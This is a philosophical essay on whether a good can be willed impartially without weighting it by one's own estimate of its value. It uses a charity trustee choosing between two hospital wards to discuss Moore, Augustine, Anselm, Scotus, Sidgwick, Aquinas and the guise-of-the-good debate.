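# Willing a good for its own worth: can one's own estimate of value be left out?

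## The question and the terms it needs

Value theory is the branch of ethics that deals with what is good and bad, and how good or bad it is. It differs from the theory of right and wrong action, which applies only to what people do voluntarily. Hurka points out in *Value Theory* that any state of the world can be good or evil. The pain of an unforeseeable accident, for example, is an evil even though nobody did anything wrong. The two subjects meet whenever someone has to choose between goods. Consequentialists hold that one ought always to bring about the best outcome, and most of their opponents accept at least some duty to do good, so nearly everyone needs a way to tell a greater good from a lesser one.

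To favour the greater good, a person must judge which good is greater. That judgement is the person's own, rests on what they happen to know and notice, and may be wrong. Yet being impartial means giving no good extra weight because of whose it is or who is judging it. Doing without an estimate may not be possible, since many philosophers hold that people can only will what seems good to them, a thesis called the guise of the good. If every choice depends on the chooser's own estimate, can anyone will the good impartially? The answer depends largely on what "weighting by one's own estimate" means, because the phrase covers two different things.

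For example, a trustee of a medical charity might have money for only one project. She can fund a nearby ward, where the money will relieve 40 patients, or a distant ward, where it will relieve 60. All hundred patients are in equal pain, so relieving the 60 is the greater good. If their pain differed in intensity, comparing the number of patients might not be enough. On one view that Hurka describes, intense pain has disproportionate weight, so it is more important to relieve one person's intense pain than two people's pains of just over half that intensity.

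### Value in itself and value for its own sake

Funding a hospital ward is good because the money pays for treatment, and treatment relieves pain. If someone then asks why relief is good, the answer may be that it just is. *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses a similar chain of questions to introduce the traditional idea of intrinsic value. Money and treatment have instrumental value, meaning they are a means to something else that is good. Relief has intrinsic value, the worth a thing has in itself, whatever its use to anyone. The philosopher G. E. Moore proposed testing for intrinsic value by imagining a thing existing in absolute isolation and asking whether its existence would be good. He thought that clear thinking of this sort would put an end to hedonism, the view that only pleasure is intrinsically good. A hedonist has to prefer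 a world containing only pleasure to one with slightly less pleasure but also knowledge, love and beauty, and Moore found that absurd.

Korsgaard (1996), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, argued that philosophers had confused the distinction between ends and means with the distinction between things that have their goodness in themselves and things that get it from elsewhere. Separating the two makes room for final value, the worth a thing has for its own sake, which might depend on the thing's relations to other things. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, offer the example of a dress that belonged to Princess Diana. Admirers value the dress for its own sake, but they do so because it was hers, not because of anything in the fabric. One could object that the dress is only a means to a connection with Diana. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen reply that a wish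 for connection may explain why people came to value the dress without implying that they value it merely as a means. A follower of the philosopher W. D. Ross would still disagree, and would say that the value belongs to the fact that the dress was Diana's and not to the dress.

Relief from pain is good on any of these views, so the trustee doesn't need to settle the dispute. But the dispute bears on the wider puzzle, because if a dress can get its final value from its relation to Diana, then perhaps a thing can get some of its worth from its relation to the person judging it.

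Being good also differs from being good *for* somebody. If John is a villain, his health is good for him, but one might deny that it is good in itself. Korsgaard (2025), in *Selections from The Natural History of the Good*, argues that everything good is good for someone, and that people call a thing "just plain good" when they have decided that it is worth pursuing. She also concludes that aggregation makes no sense, which would trouble the trustee. On her view, relief is good for each of the sixty distant patients, but there is no extra person for whom the sixty reliefs amount to more than the forty. The example assumes, against Korsgaard, that equal reliefs to different people add up.

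### Estimates, weights and degrees of belief

An estimate is an agent's judgement of how good something is. Estimates shift with information and mood, but the value itself does not. The distant ward can relieve sixty people whatever the trustee has written in her notes. Weight is how much a good counts in an agent's desires or choices. An agent with a perfect estimate could still apply lopsided weights. If the trustee lets each patient's relief count for 1, the distant ward scores 60 and the nearby one 40.

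Credence is a degree of belief, from 0 (certainty that something is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, gives the example of a weather forecaster to whom he defers completely. Given that her probability for rain is 60%, his credence in rain is 0.6.

The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by one's credence that it will come about. Suppose the trustee hears that the distant ward may never open, in which case the money would relieve nobody, and her credence that it will open is 0.6. The distant ward then has an expected value of 0.6 × 60 = 36, against a certain 40 for the nearby ward, so the nearby ward is the better bet on this measure. If her credence were 0.8, the distant ward would have an expected value of 48 and would be the better bet. A trustee who funds the ward with fewer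 patients may therefore be making no mistake and showing no favouritism.

### Whose reasons, and whose preference

Philosophers often discuss impartiality by asking what sort of reason a person has. Thomas Nagel, whose definition appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, called a reason agent-neutral if one can give its general form without essential reference to the person who has it, and agent-relative if one cannot. Suppose someone has reason to phone a friend because the call would make the friend happy. The reason could come from either of these principles:

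- For any person *p* and act *A*, if *A* will make someone happy, then *p* has reason to promote *A*.
- For any person *p* and act *A*, if *A* will make *p*'s friend happy, then *p* has reason to promote *A*.

The principle about "someone" is agent-neutral. Under it, calling a stranger who would enjoy the call just as much would do equally well. The principle about "*p*'s friend" is agent-relative, because *p* appears in the condition. Derek Parfit, who introduced the two terms, said that agent-neutral theories give everyone the same aims, while agent-relative theories give different people different aims. If a trustee lives beside each ward and both want to relieve as much pain as possible, they will agree about where the money should go. If each wants to relieve her own neighbours, they will compete for it.

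Whether a principle is agent-neutral depends on its content, not on who does the judging. An estimate comes in only when somebody applies the principle to a case. "Relieve the most pain" does not mention the trustee, but she still has to work out in which ward she can relieve the most.

The fitting-attitude account of value has a similar gap. It holds that to be good is to be a fitting object of favour, and to be better is to be a fitting object of preference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value*, a response is fitting when its object merits it. Defenders of the account use it to answer Peter Geach, who argued that nothing is simply good, only good as a particular kind of thing, such as a toaster or a singer. Even someone who shares Geach's doubts can understand what it is for a thing to merit a response.

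Who should respond depends on what is being valued. Something awesome calls for awe from anyone, while a shameful act calls for shame only from the person who did it, or perhaps also from those close to that person. If the distant ward is better in an agent-neutral way, it merits everyone's preference, including that of a trustee who lives beside the nearby one, though critics object that close ties can make a different preference fitting. On an objective reading of "fitting", facts that nobody knows can settle what merits preference, much as a person can be blameworthy without anyone knowing it, so a trustee can sincerely prefer the wrong ward. An incentive can't make a preference fitting either. If a demon will kill you unless you value a cup of mud, you have a reason to value the mud even though it is worthless.

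### What "relative" can mean

The perceived relative value of a good is the worth it seems to have when someone measures it by how it affects them, or by how it compares with whatever else they are considering. People easily confuse these two measures.

Ownership is one way a thing can be connected to the person valuing it. *The Endowment Effect and Beliefs About the Market* (Achtypi, Ashby and colleagues, 2020) examines the finding that people put a higher value on an item when they own it than when they do not. Researchers often take this to mean that owning a thing changes how much worth people see in it. But an owner may instead hold out for a higher price because they think the item sells for more on the market. An observer who knows only the asking price cannot tell which explanation is right.

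Comparison with the surroundings needs no such tie. A $30 bottle of wine can look expensive on a list that stops at $35 and cheap on a list that runs to $300. Relief for 60 patients looks generous beside relief for 40 and small beside a project that would reach 6,000, though the 60 feel as much relief in either case. Some comparison is harmless and unavoidable, since calling one good greater than another is comparing them. It becomes an error when the other options change how good a thing seems, and not merely where it ranks. A stranger could make that error without having a stake in either ward, and a trustee devoted to her neighbours might never make it.

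### Using one's own judgement and favouring it

"Weighting by one's own estimate" can mean using a judgement that happens to be one's own, or giving a judgement extra weight *because* it is one's own. Marušić and White (2023), in *Disagreement and alienation*, describe a tension between the two in the case of belief. When you make up your mind, your own evaluation of the evidence is in a sense what ultimately counts, but an opinion is no more likely to be right because it is yours.

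In an example from David Christensen, two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic add a 20% tip to a restaurant bill, split the total and round up to the nearest dollar. One gets $43 and the other $45. Suppose the bill was $71. The tip is $14.20 and the total is $85.20, so each share is $42.60, which rounds up to $43. The friend who gets $43 relies on his own arithmetic, as he must to reach any figure. He would be doing something different if he argued that $43 is more likely to be correct because he is the one who got it.

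A thought experiment of Earl Conee's, which Marušić and White also discuss, shows the difference. Equally able experts disagree about some proposition, X. You learn that you are one of the experts who accept X, but not what X is. This gives you no better reason to accept it. If you also learn that X is a claim about free will that you have studied for years, you can recall the arguments that persuaded you. Marušić and White think it would then be natural to conclude that you do have better reason to accept X. But your confidence comes from the arguments, not from the fact that the opinion is yours.

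There is a good case that nobody can avoid *using* their own judgement. *Epistemological Egoism and Agent-Centered Norms*, an essay on a philosophy blog, makes it with a regress argument. You cannot first collect evidence that the way things appear to you is reliable, because that evidence would have to reach you through further appearances. This seems right, but it shows only that you have to start from how things appear to you, not that your verdict should count for more than that of someone you consider just as reliable.

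Philosophers disagree on that further point. Elga defends the "equal weight view", on which you should give such a person's assessment the same weight as your own. His main argument is that you could otherwise come to think yourself the better judge merely by noting your disagreements and assuming that the other person made most of the mistakes. In a passage that Kelly (2006) quotes, Henry Sidgwick similarly said that if I have no more reason to suspect error in another mind than in mine, comparing our judgements leaves me neutral. David Enoch argues the opposite, on the grounds that nobody can eliminate the first-person perspective. Lee, in *When Self-Trust and Peer-Trust Collide*, considers this the most compelling defence of trusting oneself more, but still rejects it as a general rule. The view that disagreement should significantly lower one's confidence has also met with a largely negative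 reception, according to *More hope for conciliationism* (2025).

The trustee can go wrong in either way. If she counts every patient equally but wrongly believes that the nearby ward would relieve 50 patients and the distant one 45, she will fund the nearby ward by mistake. If she knows the correct figures, 40 for the nearby ward and 60 for the distant one, but counts each of her neighbours double, she will get 80 against 60 and fund the nearby ward out of partiality. Twenty fewer people get relief in both cases, but the remedies are different. The even-handed trustee will change her mind when she sees the correct figures. The partial trustee already knows them, and would choose the distant ward only if it relieved more than 80 patients.

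A trustee can also be partial to her own estimate. The trustee who believes 50 for the nearby ward and 45 for the distant one might have a colleague who reports 40 and 60, and whose past counts have been exactly as accurate as hers. If she gives the two reports equal weight, the averages are 45 and 52.5, and she switches to the distant ward. She would have to weight her own report more than four times as heavily as his to keep preferring the nearby ward. If her only reason for doing so is that the report is hers, she is being partial to it, and better arithmetic will not correct that.

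## Telling a good's own value from its value to oneself

An estimate can be accurate and still measure the wrong thing. Suppose the trustee's mother is one of the 40 patients in the nearby ward. The trustee could correctly work out that funding that ward would do more for her own life than funding the distant one, and still not know which project does more good. Before she checks her figures, she has to decide whether they should measure the value of the relief itself or its value to her.

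### Augustine's two rankings

In *City of God*, written in the early fifth century, Augustine ranked the same things in two ways, by their nature and by their usefulness. By nature, living things stand above lifeless ones, and living things that can feel stand above those that cannot, so animals come above trees. People come above cattle because they are intelligent, and angels come above people because they are immortal. The ranking by usefulness varies with what each person needs or enjoys, and it often puts a lifeless thing above a living one. Most people would rather have bread in the house than mice, and gold rather than fleas. Augustine adds that people would wipe such creatures out if they could, either because they don't know the creatures' place in nature or because they put their own convenience first.

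Augustine also observed that buyers often gave more for a horse than for a slave, and more for a jewel than for a maid, although he thought that human nature had the highest dignity. A buyer who paid those prices need not have believed that a horse was a better being than a person, because he was paying for what he expected to get out of the purchase. Augustine's explanation is that people in need judge a thing by how it meets the need, and people who want pleasure judge it by how it will feel, while someone who simply contemplates nature considers what the thing is worth in itself.

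There is nothing wrong with preferring bread to mice when you are hungry. The mistake is to conclude that something is worth less because it is less use to you, and the wish to abolish fleas shows how far people can take this. One can accept this point without accepting Augustine's ranking, which few people would now defend in full. Augustine himself doesn't treat it as final. He says that will and love carry so much weight in rational beings that, by the scale of justice, good men are worth more than bad angels. So even someone who has put usefulness aside may have more than one scale to choose from.

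In *The order of love*, a chapter of *On Christian Doctrine*, Augustine says that a just and holy person "forms an unprejudiced estimate of things" and keeps their affections under control. Such a person doesn't love a lesser thing more than a greater one, or love two things equally when one deserves more. Estimating correctly and loving accordingly are separate demands, because someone can know that a stranger's life matters more than their own comfort and still care more about the comfort. Augustine asks people to correct their estimates, and nowhere suggests that they could do without them.

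An "unprejudiced" estimate still needs a standard. Augustine says that we should love another person more than our own body, because another person can join us in enjoying God and a body cannot. He measures the worth of both by their relation to God. Readers who do not share his theology need some other standard, but they can still agree that it is wrong to measure a good's worth by how much it does for them.

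### Two inclinations of the will

Knowing that there are two rankings doesn't explain how anyone could follow the one that ignores their own advantage. Anselm of Canterbury, writing in the late eleventh century, thought the will has two basic inclinations, one for advantage and one for justice. Hare (2000), in *Scotus on Morality and Nature*, traces this view to Augustine's teaching that people should enjoy God and only use everything else.

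Haratine's *How Anselm Separates Morality from Happiness* goes through Anselm's argument for the two inclinations in detail. Anselm imagines an angel that God builds one part at a time. At first the angel has the power to will but no disposition to will anything in particular. It can't will anything, because each act of will would need an earlier one to start it, without end. God then gives it only an inclination towards happiness. Now it can choose, and it can even turn down something pleasant, as a person might refuse a bagel after a large meal, but only because it expects to be happier that way. Anselm thinks this angel deserves no more praise or blame than a horse eating grass. An angel with only an inclination towards justice would deserve no praise either, since it could not help willing what is just. To be just, the angel needs both inclinations, so that it can want its own happiness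 and still keep to what is right for its own sake.

Anselm did not think the things people want for themselves are bad. Wanting success becomes wrong when someone puts it ahead of doing right by themselves and others. Schumacher (2024), in *The Two-Wills Theory in the Franciscan Tradition*, therefore describes Anselm's idea of justice as putting greater goods before lesser ones, which is very close to what an impartial trustee tries to do.

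Scholars disagree about whether, for Anselm, the inclination towards justice gives the angel a second goal or only restrains its pursuit of happiness. Anselm writes that nobody wills anything unless they think it benefits them in some way. If he meant this without exception, even the just angel ultimately seeks its own benefit. But Haratine thinks justice is a separate goal, and notes that the sentence comes midway through the thought experiment, when the angel has only the inclination towards happiness. Anselm also says in the same passage that everyone wants their own well-being but not everyone wants justice, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that justice is just well-being pursued in moderation.

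John Duns Scotus, a Franciscan philosopher who died in 1308, adapted Anselm's two inclinations. Anselm believed that human beings lost the inclination for justice when Adam sinned and could regain it only through grace, while Scotus thought that everyone is born with it. Schumacher argues that Scotus owed more to earlier Franciscans than to Anselm. In the passage she quotes, Scotus says that the inclination for advantage pulls the will as strongly as possible towards what is advantageous, and that the inclination for justice moderates this pull. The will can hold back from an act altogether or perform it less intensely. The trustee, for example, could decide against funding the nearby ward, or she could still want to fund it, but less strongly.

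### What did Scotus mean by justice?

On what Dowd, in *And Thy Neighbor as Thyself*, calls the Standard Reading, the inclination for advantage moves people to want things for their own benefit, and the inclination for justice lets them aim at something else. Supporters of this reading disagree about whether justice moves people to love things because they are good in themselves or to love other people for their own sake. A trustee could fund a ward because relief from pain is good or because she cares about the patients, and these are different motives. *The moderating will in John Duns Scotus*, a thesis, draws a similar contrast between advantage, which inclines us to love a thing as suitable to us, and justice, which inclines us to love it for its own sake.

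If the Standard Reading is right, Scotus supplies the motive that Augustine's order of nature seems to require. Thomas Williams thinks this reading is wrong and contradicts Scotus's own statements. In his view, Scotus was trying to explain how the will can be free. Aquinas had traced the will's freedom to reason, which, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Theories of Practical Reason*, presents the good to the will. Scotus wanted something stronger, a power to will otherwise at the very moment of choosing. Williams argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Duns Scotus* that by the last of Scotus's three discussions of the fallen angels, only the names of Anselm's two inclinations remain. "The affection for advantage" now refers to the will as an appetite guided by the intellect, and "the affection for justice" to the will as free.

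This greatly affects what Scotus can offer the trustee. A will can be free to resist an appetite without having a second appetite that responds to what things are worth. It then needs some other guide, which on Williams's reading is the moral law, most of which holds only because God willed it. God obliged us to honour our parents and could have obliged us to honour our cousins too. If so, a person who wills justly is following a command and may be paying no attention to how much each good is worth. Other scholars dispute this account of the moral law.

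The passage that Schumacher quotes gives Williams some support, since Scotus says in it that the two inclinations are "nothing other than the same will". But Dowd finds conclusive evidence for the Standard Reading, and also evidence for an alternative on which the inclination for advantage makes people want things for the benefit of others they love as well. Dowd thinks Scotus held both views, and he reconciles them with the idea of an elastic self. Justice lets me love someone for their own sake, in response to their goodness. Once I love them, I see their good as part of mine, so my ordinary concern for my own advantage makes me want things for their benefit too.

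This account of friendship is attractive, and it makes it hard to sort desires neatly into selfish and unselfish ones. It helps less with strangers. The trustee's self may expand to include her mother, but it will include the 60 patients in the distant ward only if she first manages to love them.

Whichever reading is correct, none of these writers wants people to get rid of the inclination for advantage. *The moderating will in John Duns Scotus* concludes that nobody can go on choosing for long without it, so living morally means keeping it in order. The trustee can still want her mother to get well, as long as she doesn't let that decide which ward is the better project.

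### Sidgwick and the point of view of the universe

Could someone with no particular love for strangers be *argued* into caring about their good? Henry Sidgwick tried to do this in *The Methods of Ethics*. Paytas (2015), in *Bound to Aim at Good Generally*, sets out the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

- From the point of view of the universe, no individual's good is more important than anyone else's.
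- A rational being is bound to aim at good generally, and not merely at a particular part of it.
- Therefore each person is morally bound to regard anyone else's good as much as their own, except in so far as they judge it to be less, "when impartially viewed", or less certainly knowable or attainable.

Sidgwick's conclusion lets people discount another person's good if they *judge* it to be smaller or harder to secure, so he expects them to use their own estimates. The trustee may favour the nearby ward because the distant one might never open. She may also take into account that she knows what her mother needs and has only a brief report on the patients far away. But she is not allowed to favour the nearby ward just because the mother it would help is her own.

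An egoist, who holds that each person ought to pursue only their own good, can accept both premises and still resist the conclusion by saying that "good" always means good for somebody. On this view, my happiness is good for me and yours is good for you, so neither matters more than the other, and there is no general good for both of us to aim at. The egoist can agree that reason requires me to aim at good generally, but takes this to mean that I should care about the whole of my own life and not just this afternoon.

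Sidgwick never found an answer to this that satisfied him. It seemed to him just as certain that nobody can rationally give up their own happiness for something else. He called the result a dualism of practical reason. When a person's own happiness conflicts with the general good, reason supports both sides, and the choice has to depend on non-rational impulses.

Derek Parfit and Roger Crisp, who admire Sidgwick and share much of his outlook, object to a different part of the argument. They agree that everyone's welfare is part of a universal good, but deny that a rational person must aim at all of it equally. They think a person's reasons depend on how the person is related to a good as well as on how good it is. Paytas defends Sidgwick against them, and holds that people should have equal fundamental concern for everyone's equal good and favour their own families only where there is an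 impartial justification.

The egoist's objection is a bigger problem for the trustee's first task than the objection from Parfit and Crisp. If Parfit and Crisp are right, she can truthfully say that the distant ward is the better project and then ask whether she has a stronger reason to fund the other one. If the egoist is right, she can't estimate which project is simply better, because there are only facts about which is better for her, for her mother and for each of the other patients.

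### Moore on "my own good"

G. E. Moore learned much of his ethics from Sidgwick, but he thought the egoist's reply made no sense. In *Principia Ethica* (1903) he asked what "my own good" could mean. He argued that a thing can be mine, and so can my possession of it, but its *goodness* cannot. So when I call something my own good, I must mean either that the thing is good or that it is good that I should have it. Either way, I am saying that something is good absolutely, and if it is, everyone else has as much reason to aim at it as I do. Moore concluded that egoism contradicts itself, because the egoist says of each person's happiness that it is the only good, and many different things cannot each be the only good.

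Moore can allow that it sometimes matters who has what. Hurka (2003), in *Moore in the Middle*, explains Moore's principle of organic unities, on which a whole can be worth more than its parts would be worth separately. For example, a mother's recovery and her daughter's being there to see it might be worth 5 each separately but 15 together. It would then be better for this daughter, rather than someone else, to be at the bedside. But a stranger would have just as much reason to want her there, and the same extra value would arise whenever a daughter in the distant ward saw her own mother recover.

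The weak point in Moore's argument is his assumption that goodness is a simple, indefinable property that a thing either has or lacks. Sidgwick, as Hurka points out, had defined the good as what one ought to desire. On that definition, an egoist can say that each person ought to desire their own happiness, and what counts as good can then vary from person to person without contradiction. He doesn't have to say that his happiness is the only good. Sidgwick thought one could argue with an egoist who claims that his happiness is good from the point of view of the universe, but not with one who says only that he ought to pursue it.

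So Moore's argument does not refute a careful egoist. It is more effective against people who favour themselves without being egoists, which probably describes most of us. When the trustee tells her board that her mother's pain is terrible and that they must do something, she expects people who have never met her mother to agree. She is treating her mother's relief as a good that everyone has a reason to want, so she can't consistently say that equal relief in the distant ward is good only for the people who get it.

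### Is anything good absolutely?

Some philosophers reject the idea of absolute goodness. Geach claimed that things are only ever good as members of a kind, because he thought "good" works like "big". A red car is red and is a car, but a big flea is not simply big, because "big" here means big *for a flea*. Judith Jarvis Thomson built on his argument and concluded that "there is no such thing as goodness".

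Tucker (2017), in *The Concept of Intrinsic Goodness*, replies that Thomson criticizes the wrong target. Thomson takes Moore to believe in a single property that a good act, a good dryer and a good lesson all share, so that a good toaster would be a toaster that also has this property. Tucker is willing to give up this property and argues that it would be useless anyway. If something were not good in any respect, it would be a good counterexample to the claim that everything is good in some respect, and so it would be good in some respect. It follows that everything has the property, and nobody could make the world better by producing more of it.

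According to Tucker, Moore cared about intrinsic value. In a second preface to *Principia Ethica*, Moore wrote that people use the word "good" for more than one predicate, and that the one he meant depends only on the intrinsic nature of the things that have it. A toaster can be an excellent toaster and have no value of this kind.

This seems right about Moore, but Tucker accepts that intrinsic goodness is a kind of absolute goodness, and some critics find absolute goodness of any kind just as objectionable. If they are right, Moore's argument about "my own good" fails, because it relies on something being good absolutely. The trustee would also lose the most straightforward way of saying that relief for 60 is better than relief for 40.

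Even if everything good is good *for* someone, it does not follow, as an egoist might claim, that each person should pursue only what is good for them. Anyone can recognise that relief would be good for a stranger, and that fact may give anyone a reason to help. The agent-neutral principle about making someone happy does not even use the word "good". A trustee who doubts that anything is good absolutely can still ask what people would have most reason to prefer if they had no tie to either ward. Korsgaard's objection to aggregation shows that she would need an argument for adding up the benefits to different people, but a follower of Moore would need one too.

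### Restating the reason without oneself

The trustee can't settle all of this before her board meets, but she can check which kind of value is moving her, whether or not she believes in absolute goodness. First, she writes down her reason for wanting to fund the nearby ward, in the words that come naturally: "My mother is in pain, and the money would relieve her." Then she rewrites it without mentioning herself: "A woman in the nearby ward is in pain, and the money would relieve her." Finally, she asks whether the second sentence moves her as much as the first.

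In her case it probably won't. If every other patient's relief counts for 1, the nearby ward comes out ahead only if her mother's relief counts for more than 21. Nothing in the rewritten sentence justifies that figure, since it describes one woman whose pain is no worse than anyone else's. If the trustee still finds the nearby ward more attractive when she reads it, she should look for a reason she has left out. If the attraction fades, it depended on the woman being her mother.

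A rewritten reason can easily still depend on who the trustee is, even if it names nobody. She cannot apply "Everyone should help their own mother", for example, without first finding out which patient is *her* mother. She should write for a reader who has no relatives in either ward, but keep the facts that would matter to anyone. If she is the only person who can get the money to the nearby ward before it closes, she can write "only one person can get the money there in time". If she promised the ward the money, she can write "the charity's trustee promised the money" and let the reader decide how much a promise should count.

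Another danger is that "a woman in the nearby ward" is a duller phrase than "my mother", and people may respond less to a dull description whoever it is about. The trustee can make the comparison fairer by giving the woman a name and an age, describing her pain, and describing a patient in the distant ward just as fully.

A person can also give a reason that doesn't mention themselves and still be motivated by their own good. *Friend and Hero* (2010), an article on Scotus and Aristotle, considers the suggestion that someone could be virtuous and yet ultimately seek every good for the sake of their own. Such a person might sincerely write "the patients will be out of pain" and care about it mainly because they enjoy being generous. It helps to keep asking why the stated reason matters until there are no more answers, and to rewrite the last answer instead of the first. It also helps to imagine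 the personal benefit gone. Moral Apologetics' *John Hare's God's Command, Chapter 3*, a summary of part of a book by the philosopher John Hare, separates Scotus's two inclinations in much the same way, by supposing that God required something of us that God does not require. The trustee can suppose that nobody, including the patients, will ever find out who funded the distant ward, and see whether she still wants to fund it.

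An estimate can pass the check and still be incorrect. A trustee who has the patient numbers wrong can rewrite her reason without mentioning herself, and it will move her just as strongly towards the wrong ward. Nor has a trustee who fails the check necessarily done anything wrong. Parfit and Crisp would say she may have a special reason to help her mother, and Graham Oddie and Allan Hazlett have tried to explain how someone can want one of two equal goods more than the other. But she should no longer tell the board that the nearby ward is the better project.

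She also needs to check whether she is judging the good by its usefulness to people in general, herself included. A person who wants fleas abolished "because they bite me" can change this to "because they bite people" and feel just as strongly about it. His reason no longer mentions him, but he is still ranking fleas by their usefulness to human beings, and Augustine would say that he has not yet asked what a flea is worth in itself.

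## Whether anything can be willed without an estimate of its value

Once the trustee's reason no longer refers to her mother, it still includes her judgement that one ward would do more good than the other, and that judgement may be wrong. Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, gave an argument that seems to rule out dropping this judgement too and directly willing whichever project is better.

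### Aquinas on the apprehended good

In *The Objects of the Will*, a question in his *Summa Theologiae*, Aquinas asks whether people can will anything except the good. He answers that they can't, but that the good they will may be only an apparent one. His reasoning goes roughly as follows, with premise 5 added to connect it to estimates:

1. The will is a rational appetite, and an appetite is an inclination towards something.
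2. Every inclination is towards something good.
3. Every inclination follows from a form. A natural inclination follows from a form that exists in nature, while the will follows from a form that the person apprehends.
4. So the will tends towards what the person apprehends as good, whether or not it is good in reality.
5. To apprehend something as good is to make an estimate of its value.
6. So nobody can will anything without an estimate of its value.

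For Aquinas, a form is roughly what makes a thing the kind of thing it is. A plant grows towards the light because of what it is, and the light does not have to seem good to it. The trustee acts on her understanding of things, so a brochure for a ward that didn't exist could make her want to fund it.

Aquinas considers the objection that the will should be able to pursue bad things as well as good ones, just as sight takes in black as well as white. He replies that the will deals with both, by desiring the good and avoiding the bad. He calls this avoidance *noluntas*, or "willing-against".

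Many modern readers will doubt premise 2. Aquinas supports it by saying that things incline only towards what resembles and suits them, and that everything is good in so far as it exists. Willows (2022), in *Good, Actually*, points out that Aquinas and Aristotle applied this principle to planets, plants and internal organs as well as to people. Willows thinks that modern philosophers have weakened the thesis by separating it from this theory of nature. That may be so, but someone who doesn't accept the theory will want another reason to believe premise 2.

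For premise 5, Aquinas requires only that the thing seem good, and a thing can seem good to someone who has no view on *how* good it is. A man who orders soup presumably sees something good in it, but he may have no opinion on how it compares with the salad. The trustee does have to compare, because she wants the greater of two goods, and she can't choose a ward *as* the greater good unless it seems greater to her.

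### Belief, appearance and correctness

The modern case for premise 2 relies on how people explain what they do. Tenenbaum, in *The Guise of the Good*, imagines asking someone why they are pumping water. If they answer that they want the water to flow another mile south, we still don't understand, and we ask why. If they say it will reach children who have no clean water, we stop asking, because we can see what they think is good about it. Elizabeth Anscombe, whose book *Intention* (1957) revived interest in the old thesis, held that such questions keep arising until the person mentions something desirable.

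The thesis covers people who see the good correctly as well as people who are fooled, so the word "guise" can mislead by suggesting a disguise. Orsi (2026), in *Sub Specie Boni, Sub Ratione Boni*, counted 69 places where Aquinas writes that we will things "under the aspect of good" and only six where he uses a phrase closer to "under the semblance of good", nearly always for people deceived by a false appearance.

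Philosophers disagree about what it is for a thing to seem good to someone. In *On the Guise of the Good*, Raz (2008) thinks it is a matter of belief. People who act intentionally know what they are doing and do it because of what they believe about it. This suggests that they approve of it and so believe there is some good in it. They don't have to be thinking about that belief when they act. Raz gives the example of his belief that his mother was 30 when he was born, which he had probably not thought about for twenty years.

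Raz tests this on a miner who votes to keep a colliery open, though he has no hope that it will stay open, and says he is acting on principle. The miner might deny that his vote does any good, but Raz counts acting on a sound principle as one way for an action to have value. The thesis is harder to apply to a grown man who slaps the bathwater and explains that "that's what fish do". Raz says that, without other evidence, the fact that the man did it intentionally may itself be the ground for saying he saw some good in it. He denies that this makes the thesis circular, because we can likewise infer that someone believes his brother is unmarried from his belief that his brother is a bachelor. Raz admits that inferring the man's belief this way works only if the thesis is already secure.

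Other philosophers compare wanting with perception. In one illusion, two lines of equal length still look unequal to someone who has measured them. Tenenbaum uses this illusion to explain Gary Watson's example of a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. Hitting him looks good to the player even though he knows it isn't. On this view, a person can want something without believing that it has any value.

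On a correctness version, willing something might be correct only if the thing is good, just as a belief is correct only if it is true, whatever the believer thinks about truth. This has the advantage that a small child can want a drink without having the concept of goodness. But a standard can apply to people who have no idea of it. *Intelligibility and the Guise of the Good* (Boswell 2018) describes a theory on which people's dispositions lead them towards the good "blindly", much as a marble rolls to the bottom of a bowl. If that were enough for willing the good, no estimate would be necessary. Defenders such as Tenenbaum add that to intend something is to *take* it to be good, much as to believe something is to take it to be true, so willing would again involve a kind of estimate.

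Boswell doubts that taking an action to be good is enough. He describes a man called Dave who knelt in the road one night in front of a car, which stopped just short of him. Kneeling had seemed to Dave to make perfect sense and to be what he should do, but he couldn't tell the driver why, and 25 years later he still didn't know. Boswell thinks that people who act for a reason see some particular point in what they do, and this favours versions in which the good appears in what they believe or perceive. A trustee who felt strongly that she should fund the distant ward, but saw no point in doing so, would be in Dave's position.

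### Can people will what does not seem good to them?

Some philosophers accept that people call what they want good, but think they do so *because* they want it. Hobbes and Spinoza both wrote along these lines, as Orsi discusses in *The modern guise of the good*. If they are right, the estimate follows the desire and so can't guide it. Orsi also reports Matthew Kisner's more careful reading of Spinoza, on which the ideas contained in a desire, such as the idea of a cake as delicious, justify calling the cake good. This reading brings Spinoza somewhat closer to Aquinas.

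Michael Stocker objected that the good does not always attract people and that the bad sometimes does. Willows reports his point that people can grow bitter or jaded and lose interest in a goal they still recognise as good. This doesn't affect Aquinas's argument, which requires that whatever people will seems good to them but doesn't require them to pursue everything that seems good. Stocker's other cases, in which people want to harm themselves or others, are a more serious challenge to the argument.

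Velleman (1992), in *The Guise of the Good*, tries to explain how people can want things that they know to be bad. Believing something and fantasising about it both involve regarding it as true, but only the believer is trying to get the truth right. You can assume for the sake of argument that you are five inches taller than you are, but you can't believe it. Velleman argues that desire is more like fantasy in this respect. To want something is to regard it as something to be brought about, and the only thing you have to get right is whether it is attainable, since you can wish for the impossible but can't desire it. Wanting a thing is not a judgement of value, because it isn't an attempt to find out whether the thing is worth having.

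In his most difficult case, a man in despair stays at home, curses the day he was born and smashes some crockery. He smashes it because doing so is worthless, and he would avoid it if it seemed good, or even good for someone in despair. He isn't doing it to feel better, since trying to feel better strikes him as absurd.

Defenders usually reply to such cases by looking for a good that the critic has missed. Tenenbaum suggests that a jealous lover who smashes a picture of his beloved may see something good in breaking it, even if he sees nothing good in a broken picture. Anscombe said that Satan, who takes evil as his good, might value the freedom of a will that does not submit. Velleman complains that this produces "a rather sappy Satan", who loves liberty and glory like anyone else. Tenenbaum answers persuasively that Satan shows no interest in foul-tasting food or badly played music, although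 they are bad too, so it is doubtful that badness as such attracts him. Raz also defends the thesis in *The Guise of the Bad*, where he distinguishes doing something for the reason that it is bad from being moved by the features that make it bad.

None of this quite deals with Velleman's crockery example, in which the man would drop the action as soon as it looked good to him. One could say that smashing things seems *called for* to him. Boswell thinks "Guise of Justificatory Force" would be a more accurate name for the thesis in any case, and Velleman himself allows that the man is doing what makes sense in light of his mood. But something can seem called for without seeming valuable, so this defence saves the thesis by giving up its claim about estimates of value.

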